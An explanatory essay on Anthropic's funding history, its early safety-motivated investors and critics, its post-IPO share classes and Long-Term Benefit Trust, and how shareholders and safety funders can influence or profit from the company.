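In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier backed DeepMind. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In Anthropic's announcement (2021), chief executive Dario Amodei said he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission". The announcement gave no valuation, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom Anthropic invited to invest, later put the valuation at $1 billion. At that price, the investors together bought about 12% of the company.

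Accounts differ on whether Amodei or Tallinn made contact first. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn, among others. According to Semafor, Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Tallinn liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up AI development.

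The investor who leads a round often takes a seat on the board. Tallinn instead argued for giving the seat to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute and then worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. This is the clearest sign of influence by any of the early investors, though Anthropic might have picked him anyway, given the Amodeis' close ties to Open Philanthropy.

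Moskovitz became a board observer, so he could attend meetings but not vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article in which Moskovitz said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing". It is unclear whether his shares or Tallinn's carried voting rights.

The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. It was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic also lists Tallinn among the investors, and said the money would pay for large-scale experiments on the safety of AI models. FTX put in $500 million, about 70% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, and received non-voting shares, according to Tallinn.

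### Tallinn answers his critics

In 2025 a critic published an essay arguing that people worried about AI should never have supported Anthropic. The critic said the founders had sped up AI development at OpenAI and then started a company that competed with it to build more capable models. Tallinn replied in the comments and agreed with part of the criticism.

He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He argued that Anthropic would have existed without him, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. But he called the criticism fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, by which he meant that a person should choose a policy for everyone who reasons similarly, not just a single act. One investor staying out may change nothing, but if every safety-motivated investor had stayed out, Anthropic would have had to start with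 ordinary venture capital and without those investors' apparent approval.

Dai doubted that the theory works for people. Investors differ in their tolerance for risk, their ethics and their guesses about what founders intend, so one person's refusal probably isn't linked to many others'. In that case, Tallinn can't count other people's choices as consequences of his own, and he has to ask what effect his own money and name had.

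The critic's first specific charge was that an investment amounts to an endorsement. Tallinn agreed that this was a real drawback. He had hesitated over it in 2021, when he discussed it with Yudkowsky, but it still wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. He also accepted that pointing to investors who cared about safety might have helped Anthropic hire its first staff.

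Another commenter went much further, claiming that most of the early staff joined because people in AI safety seemed to endorse the lab, and that this endorsement accounted for a large part of the lab's value. Neither commenter offered evidence, such as early employees' accounts of why they joined. But Anthropic had only about 40 people at its second funding round, so a handful of recruits would have made a noticeable difference. Tallinn's apparent endorsement may have helped Anthropic more than his money did, and his argument that founders can easily raise money elsewhere doesn't apply to the endorsement.

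As a partial remedy, the critic suggested that an investor who has doubts about a lab, but expects others to fund it anyway, could publish those doubts before investing. Engineers considering a job there would know what to watch for, and the investor would find it easier to hold executives to account later.

### Does a stake keep its owner quiet?

The second charge was that investing makes it harder to criticise the lab afterwards. The commenter who stressed recruitment gave two reasons. A start-up can leave outspoken shareholders out of its next funding round, and may let them know it expects discretion. Shareholders also lose money if their criticism, or a law they support, lowers the company's value.

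Tallinn and Moskovitz have both publicly criticised Anthropic. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". In December, Tallinn told the BBC that governments should halt the training of new AI models, while people keep using existing ones. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying "that process needs to stop".

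Tallinn's stake was by then reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). A ban on training would presumably wipe out much of that. Unusually for a large shareholder, he considered it a step in the right direction when the Trump administration blocked the release of an advanced Anthropic model (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*).

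So owning a stake doesn't always keep an investor quiet. But these two men are poor guides to how most investors behave. Both were rich before Anthropic existed, and Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Both men also mostly criticise the whole industry, which is easier for a shareholder than saying that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. In 2023 Tallinn said Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. He may well have been right, but as an investor he had a financial reason to think so.

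It is also hard to know what other investors have chosen not to say. Since the listing, critics can buy Anthropic shares on the stock market, so investors have less reason to stay quiet in order to be invited to invest, but the financial pressure to stay quiet has grown for everyone whose shares have risen in value.

### Why Wei Dai said no

Dai is known for an early design for digital money and has written about the dangers of AI for many years. He turned down Anthropic's invitation to invest in its first funding round. He had read a private document in which Dario Amodei set out his thinking, and it made him doubt that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He didn't want to signal that he trusted them or that starting another AI lab was a good idea. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

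Anthropic had invited several people from the effective altruism movement and related circles to invest, and Dai suspected it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also considered a kinder explanation, that the founders wanted to be accountable to people who worried about AI, but the terms he remembers did not fit it. His money would have gone into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools money from many investors and buys the shares in its own name. The vehicle's manager, who was not known for being very concerned about the dangers of AI, would have cast all the votes.

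Dai was told that start-ups commonly do this, and he thinks that is technically true. A vehicle spares the start-up from dealing with dozens of small shareholders. But the vehicle's manager can also pass the votes through to its investors, and Dai noted that Anthropic's early investors could have had such an arrangement. Without it, Dai would have supplied money and a good name without getting a vote, though its absence doesn't show that the founders wanted to avoid scrutiny.

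He was recalling the terms about four years later and said he was working from memory. Tallinn and Moskovitz probably invested far more than he would have, and may have negotiated better terms.

By 2025, when Dai described his refusal to invest, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. A $10,000 investment made at a $1 billion valuation would then have been worth up to $1.7 million on paper, before dilution from later share sales. One reader asked whether Dai had declined for ethical reasons or because he expected a poor return. Dai pointed to a comment he had written in 2023, and said he had kept quiet before then because discussing a private document seemed like bad manners.

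Another reader thought Dai could have invested and publicly said that he wasn't endorsing Anthropic. If Anthropic had still let him invest, the disclaimer might have kept other people from taking his investment as an endorsement, but it wouldn't have removed the bias that comes from having money at stake.

### What happened to FTX's shares

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The people managing the bankruptcy took over FTX's stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic. Their job was to raise money for FTX's creditors, so they had no reason to look for buyers who cared about AI safety.

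In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold nearly 30 million of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes how three charitable investors came to buy some of them. Mike Kubzansky runs Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder. He had asked Anthropic whether it would like a shareholder interested in the mission as well as the returns. He was too late for the $750 million round then under way, but someone called him back about the FTX shares.

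Kubzansky phoned nearly a dozen foundations. Some could not get approval in time, and a couple doubted that Anthropic needed their money. The Ford Foundation invested $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares, or less than 1% of the sale. This was a secondary purchase, so the money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

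The three had no side agreements with Anthropic about its social purpose. They hoped for regular conversations with the company, and their main request was that workers have a say when employers bring in AI. Kubzansky imagined a guide to good practice that Anthropic could give its customers. He said the investors were "under no illusions" about how much influence they would have. Amazon's $4 billion investment was more than 500 times theirs.

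All three said they would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its values, because otherwise their names might make the company look better than it was. Selling would have had no visible effect on the share price of so large a company. A public statement by the Ford Foundation might have embarrassed Anthropic, but the foundation could make one without owning any shares. The $7.5 million may have bought them a better chance of getting a response from someone at Anthropic. ImpactAlpha's article, written soon after the sale, reports no concession by the company.

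### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on limits to how the US military could use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government responded by labeling the company a "supply-chain risk". Depending on how officials interpreted it, the label could have forced every company that works for the Department of Defense to stop using Anthropic's products. Investors had a lot to lose, since Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

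Anthropic's investors disagreed about what it should do in its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints, and regretted that the argument was public. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published a defence of Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the publicity to help the company, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not.

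Six people are a small sample of the roughly 270 smaller investors, and the largest shareholders matter more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met both Amodei and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up with Hegseth. Two big investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other shareholders to look for a way to resolve it. If these investors pressed Anthropic at all, they probably pressed for a compromise.

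Anthropic seems to have kept both limits. It sued the government, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The investors were not decisive in the dispute.

Mathews describes many early investors as having ties to effective altruism, and suggests this helps explain why Anthropic had supporters among its owners. But she reports no action by Tallinn or Moskovitz, so the safety-motivated investors should not be credited with keeping the company firm in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold out. The military contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, and its app became the most downloaded on both Apple and Android phones after the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Amodei might have found it harder to ignore Amazon if the dispute had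 threatened half of Anthropic's sales.

### Looking for a decision that an investor changed

None of the accounts by or about these early investors describes Anthropic changing a safety decision because one of them asked. It could still have happened, since private conversations leave few records. But when people asked Tallinn and Moskovitz to defend their investments, both had good reason to give an example, and neither seems to have done so.

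The delay in releasing Claude is the best candidate for a safety decision that these investors influenced. Anthropic had trained a first version by spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research and did not offer it to the public until 2023. Sympathetic investors had supplied most of Anthropic's money at that point. Tallinn praised the decision but described it as Anthropic's own and claimed no part in it.

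A failed request is better documented. In 2023, Anthropic declined to sign the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. The letter was not binding, so signing it would have been a small concession. If Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, could not get the company to sign, he was unlikely to get it to pause.

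### A free hand for the founders

The early investors may have mattered most by leaving the founders alone. Tallinn thinks Amodei and his colleagues did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in their first plans. He also thinks they could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. If he is right on both points, the founders could easily have replaced his money but would have had more trouble finding an investor as patient.

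The founders used this freedom to choose an unusual form of governance. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation and later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. When Anthropic announced its second funding round, Daniela Amodei said the company was working on "the culture and governance" it would need to stay safe as it grew. Shareholders interested only in returns might have resisted these arrangements. At OpenAI, investors later made some of their money conditional on ending the nonprofit's control.

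But Amazon, Google and others later invested billions in Anthropic despite these arrangements, so ordinary investors might have accepted them in 2021 too. They had less reason to accept them then, because Anthropic had no product and could not easily turn money away. The argument is therefore plausible, though nobody can check what terms a venture capital firm would have demanded.

The same freedom let the founders change direction. In 2021 Anthropic expected to focus on research in the near term. By spring 2023 it was telling potential investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, and that this would require spending $1 billion over 18 months, more than it had raised in its first two rounds combined. FTX's shares carried no votes, Moskovitz could only observe, and Tallinn had passed up a seat of his own, so none of them could have blocked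 the plan. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, was the biggest investor in the next round, and one of its partners joined the board.

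## Who holds the votes at Anthropic since its stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of it. These shares carry a vote, unlike the ones FTX bought for $500 million. But the seven founders have a majority in nearly every shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors.

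### Five classes of share

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to file a document describing its business and its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
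| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the directors the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it also decides shareholder proposals. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes.

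The founders of Alphabet and Meta lose votes when they sell their special shares. At Anthropic, the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes, however many other shares they own and however many the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they could do without losing control.

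Two rules limit the founders' power. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shares, so Class A holders decide. The share also lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders are in their joint company for 90 days in a row.

### What a 5% stake would buy

Suppose a fund that worries about AI buys 5% of the Class A shares. Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund has about 2.5%. It couldn't elect a director even if every other Class A holder voted with it, because the holders of the other 50.1% could outvote them.

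This 2.5% would be expensive. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that press reports valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. About a third are Class N, leaving roughly 12 billion Class A shares, and 5% of those would cost about $50 billion. By comparison, Engine No. 1 won three seats on Exxon's board with $40 million.

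The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, those shares make up about 14% of the class and add another 7% of the general vote. Buyers in the public offering together got 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), which carry less than 5% of the general vote. If the teacher invested her $10,000 in Anthropic at the offering price, she would own about one two-hundred-millionth of the company.

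Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon's stake is worth about four times as much as the imaginary fund's, but all of it is Class N, so the fund would have more say in a general vote. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they convert to Class A and gain votes. Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share, which would reduce other investors' influence but not the founders'.

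### Who elects the seven directors

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had chosen each director in office shortly before the listing. The last column shows who fills each seat now.

| Director in early October 2026 | Chosen before the listing by | Who fills the seat now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | General vote |
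| Daniela Amodei, president | Common shareholders | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi, Spark Capital | Investors with preferred shares | General vote |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Nobody | The trust | The trust |

Investors used to elect one board seat themselves, which gave them a small amount of power. That seat is now filled by general vote, in which the founders have a majority, so outside shareholders can no longer fill any seat on their own.

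The trust's choice isn't completely free either. Zinner reports that one of its four seats needs an additional approval. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They would presumably do this through the employees' Class E shares, which vote on "specified protections" according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

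The founders also have a place in the process of choosing Anthropic's overseers. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and doesn't require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, so at least one founder hears about the choice in advance.

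### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to give its directors a reason to weigh the public's interests against shareholders' returns when a decision could affect people far beyond the company. Under the original design, the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. They would also get advance notice of certain major decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

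The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, but by early October its appointees had outnumbered the rest of the board for a few weeks at most. It appointed Narasimhan in April. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not yet replaced him.

The trust's empty board seat mattered because Anthropic's chief executive could break ties. Under the charter in force in the summer of 2026, he had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model that summer and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei could have released it. With all four of the trust's seats filled, its directors could have outvoted him or even dismissed him. There is no public sign of a dispute like this, but by leaving the seat vacant, the trust gave up its main protection in such a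 dispute for at least four months.

The trust has five positions, one of which was also empty in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026), serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

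Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Trustees don't need to know how to evaluate a model if they can pick directors who will ask for an evaluation and understand the answer. But they have to know which candidates would stand up to the founders over a technical risk, which is hard to judge from outside the field.

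The trustees' authority is also limited to choosing directors and giving advice. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the filing that the trust doesn't set strategy or manage the company day to day. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors to do so or replace them.

### Who can overrule the trustees

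The 2023 design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details, and that nobody could tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Amazon and Google owned large stakes, and critics worried that they might supply many of the votes needed to remove the trust. An activist investor might also buy enough shares to remove it, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a gain.

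The listing removes much of this worry about investors. Amazon and Google have no general vote, and the founders could still outvote an activist who bought every Class A share on the market. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to elect or dismiss the trust's directors, because only the Class T share carries that right.

If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, and they are also the people most likely to want a new model released. The trust would then protect Anthropic much better against outside investors than against its own management. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board within days. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many joined because of its reputation for safety. But the size of the majority needed to overrule the trust, and the matters it covers, are more important for safety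 than any of the Class A rights.

Another complaint was that the trust's terms were secret. In early October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism had to be in the trust's unpublished agreement. A second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might have required the trust to appoint particular directors. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

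The prospectus disclosed, among other things, how trustees are chosen and how long they serve. It also shows that Anthropic doesn't regard the trust as permanent. According to KSL, the company has planned for the possibility that the Class T stock goes away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But those rules require them to balance several interests, and a board chosen by an indifferent owner could balance them very differently.

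### What an outside shareholder can still do

The imaginary fund with its 2.5% can still file a shareholder proposal, as long as the federal rule on such proposals remains in force. If the teacher bought her $10,000 of shares on the first day of trading, she could file one from November 2029. Class N shares don't carry the vote needed to file a proposal, so Amazon and Google can't use theirs to do so.

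A proposal that the founders oppose can't pass, and it may not stay on the ballot for long. If all the votes are cast, a proposal supported by 40% of the Class A votes gets only 20% of the total. To reach the 25% that the current rule requires after three votes, it would need about half of all Class A votes, some of which the founders hold.

A large holder can also ask to meet directors such as Hastings, the lead independent director, or Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up a board committee on safety and risk. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, want corporate law to require such a committee at AI start-ups. Anthropic already has one, but a fund has no power over who sits on it. The directors may listen out of courtesy, or because the fund knows something useful, but they don't need its vote to keep their seats.

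Shareholders have legal rights to inspect records and sue directors, which the founders can't override with their votes. At a public benefit corporation, shareholders can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. In Delaware, the plaintiffs in such a case against a listed company must together own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two hundred people with $10,000 in shares each would be enough. Someone who owns no shares can't bring this kind of suit, even if an Anthropic model has harmed her, so legal standing is one advantage of buying a stake.

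The suit would be hard to win. Directors meet the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some sensible person could approve. A board that read a safety report and still released the model would probably meet it. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety could bring the same kind of suit, because shareholders' returns are one of the interests directors must balance.

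Some owners also have power over Anthropic as its suppliers. Suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the public offering already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due within a year, so a supplier could do it serious damage by delaying a delivery. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. A supplier also has little reason to use them to slow Anthropic down, since it earns more when Anthropic buys more chips.

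### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

Harvard law professor Fried and his co-author Reiter (2026) argue that giving people without a financial stake power over investors is risky for both the mission and the investors. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and say that only one company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, had tried this before. In their view, the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

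When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling Unilever shares from their pension funds. A year later, Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who went on selling the ice cream in the territories. The independent board sued Unilever but did not get the sale reversed.

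The Ben & Jerry's board is a good example of guardians who could start a dispute but not win it. It is only one case, though, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever could also get around the board because it owned the business and ran its finances. Anthropic's trust has no parent company above it, and it elects most of the board, which hires the chief executive.

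The danger that applies most clearly to AI is that an intervention could backfire. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Anthropic's chief executive over a safety dispute, and most of the researchers left for a lab with fewer precautions. The trustees would have harmed investors and probably made AI more dangerous. OpenAI's directors came close to this in 2023. This risk is a reason to choose trustees who prepare carefully and have the staff's confidence, but it doesn't show that shareholders would do better.

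In May, before the prospectus came out, Fried and Reiter wrote that Anthropic's arrangement was better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026). They call this power a "kill switch". The critics of 2024 had objected to the same power. Whether someone wants investors to have it depends on whether they fear incompetent trustees more than a reckless race for profit.

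Anthropic takes the second view. In the filing, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In a letter to investors, the founders say they may move more slowly if that makes their systems safer, even if they fall behind competitors. They give the example of a model they held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. An ordinary board might have made the same choice, but shareholders could have voted its directors out at the next election.

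Weak voting rights have not put investors off in the past. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more control, so this doesn't show that weak voting rights cause good returns. It does suggest that buyers of such shares have usually done well.

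The founders, however, have a large financial interest in Anthropic's value. At $83 a share, each of them has about $20 billion of Class A stock. A precaution that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost each founder about $200 million, or $40 million if they first gave away the 80% they have pledged, and would cost the trustees nothing. The founders are therefore the kind of concentrated owners that Broccardo and colleagues warn about. Defenders of the founders have to rely on the founders' character and on the trust.

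Mowshowitz sees some reasons for doubt in the prospectus, where he thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. Weak shareholders allow Anthropic to slow down, but they give the founders no reason to do so.

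### A barrier to both kinds of investor

The 50.1% voting majority blocks a hedge fund that wants less safety testing as effectively as it blocks a charity that wants more. Elliott's 5% stake worried BP's managers because other shareholders might have joined Elliott and voted them out. At Anthropic, the same stake would carry half as many votes, and its owner could not vote the managers out even with other shareholders' support.

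This is probably a good trade for people who care about safety. Most stock market money belongs to people and funds that buy shares for the return, and AI proposals at the big technology companies have lately won less than a tenth of the vote on average. If Anthropic gave every share an equal vote, investors who wanted faster growth would probably outvote those who wanted more caution. But safety-motivated investors get this protection whether or not they own shares, so it isn't a reason to buy them.

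The barrier restricts investors who want profit slightly less than those who want safety, because it blocks votes but not pressure through the share price. Anthropic now reports its results every quarter. If it delayed a model and the price fell, its employees would become poorer and it would have to give up more ownership to raise money or pay new staff in shares. Investors who want profit can apply that pressure by selling after a bad quarter. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula suggests that investors who want safety could apply the same pressure only if most of the market joined them.

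An investor could still buy now, hoping for more influence later. Once Class F lapses, the Class A holders will elect three of the seven directors. But the board will then divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, so only some of those three seats will come up for election each year. If they come up one at a time, a campaign like Engine No. 1's would need three annual meetings to win them all, and the trust would still choose the other four directors. Vonk guesses that it could take five years or thirty for enough founders to leave for Class F to lapse.

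## Safety funders who hold stakes in AI labs

An Anthropic share gives its owner almost no say over the company, but the owner can still sell it at a profit and give the money to people working on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn has followed roughly this policy for years, and it could soon fund much of the field. It works even if the lab ignores its shareholders, but only if the money arrives while it can still help and the people who give and receive it keep judging the labs fairly.

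### How mission hedging works

When Tallinn answered his critics in 2025, he said his donations are needed more if AI advances faster. AI shares would probably also rise most in that case, so he would have more to give. Philanthropists call this mission hedging. A climate charity could similarly hold oil shares so that it has more money to spend if the world keeps burning oil and climate change gets worse.

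Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. An ordinary fund would grow to $150 million either way. AI shares would grow to $250 million if AI advances fast and shrink to $50 million if it advances slowly, which also averages $150 million. Suppose also that each million dollars does four times as much good if AI advances fast, because there is more danger to reduce.

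| Investment | Good done if AI is fast | Good done if AI is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund | 150 × 4 = 600 | 150 × 1 = 150 | 375 |
| AI shares | 250 × 4 = 1,000 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 525 |

The AI shares do 40% more good with the same average return. In general,

average good = average wealth × average value of a dollar + covariance of the two

where the covariance measures how far wealth and the value of a dollar rise and fall together. Both investments get 150 × 2.5, or 375, from the first part of the formula. The AI shares get another 150 from the covariance.

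The advantage of the AI shares depends on the guess that money does more good in the fast world. If a dollar did the same good in both, the AI shares would have no advantage. They would do worse than the ordinary fund if researchers had time to use money well only when progress was slow. The example also assumes that the last million does as much good as the first, which is doubtful in a small field that would struggle to hire enough good people to spend a sudden $250 million.

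AI shares are also an imperfect measure of AI progress. By one estimate, a simple portfolio of them has a correlation with progress of 0.3 at best, and mission hedging usually does worse than investing for the best return at a given level of risk. A single lab's shares can fall because a rival builds a better model. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding its founders' pledges, were worth about $156 billion on the day it listed and $144 billion two trading days later, though AI had not become less dangerous in between.

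### Money that arrives too late

Now suppose that in the fast world the foundation can sell only a fraction f of its AI shares before the money stops being useful, while it can sell the ordinary fund at any time. The AI shares then do 500f + 25 units of good on average, so they beat the ordinary fund's 375 only if the foundation can sell more than 70% of them in time.

Tallinn has called illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and agreed that his policy doesn't work well if advanced AI arrives very soon. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned essay, puts the fund's total since 2019 at $150 million. That is less than 1% of the $18 billion Tallinn's Anthropic stake was reportedly worth by December 2026. About half of his giving doesn't appear in the fund's published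 grants, but even twice the fund's total would be less than 2% of the stake's value.

Anthropic's listing makes selling much easier. The teacher with $10,000 of shares can sell them on any trading day, but most people who owned shares before the listing have to wait up to 180 days, and the founders may have to wait a year to sell some of theirs. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

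Donors may then put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable donations until the donor recommends where to send them. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so the money may stay there for years. When it reaches a safety group, the group still has to recruit people. If the most dangerous developments come in 2027, only a small part of this wealth is likely to help in time.

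### Where the money is

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion this year, including large sums for global health and animal welfare (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

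The couple have moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Bass (2026), a hostile critic writing on social media, alleges that Good Ventures holds the shares and that their value rose from $500 million to $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Nobody seems to have confirmed these figures, but they are plausible because Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to roughly $1 trillion in its last private funding round.

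The seven founders' pledges are larger and less certain. They pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and names no recipients. Each founder needs to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing to retain a say in how the controlling share votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds and still votes them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

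Staff donations are more dependable, since at least some employees have made legally binding pledges. About half the staff take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer employees. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in pledged shares and $53 billion in matching shares. The matching also gives employees a reason to pledge more.

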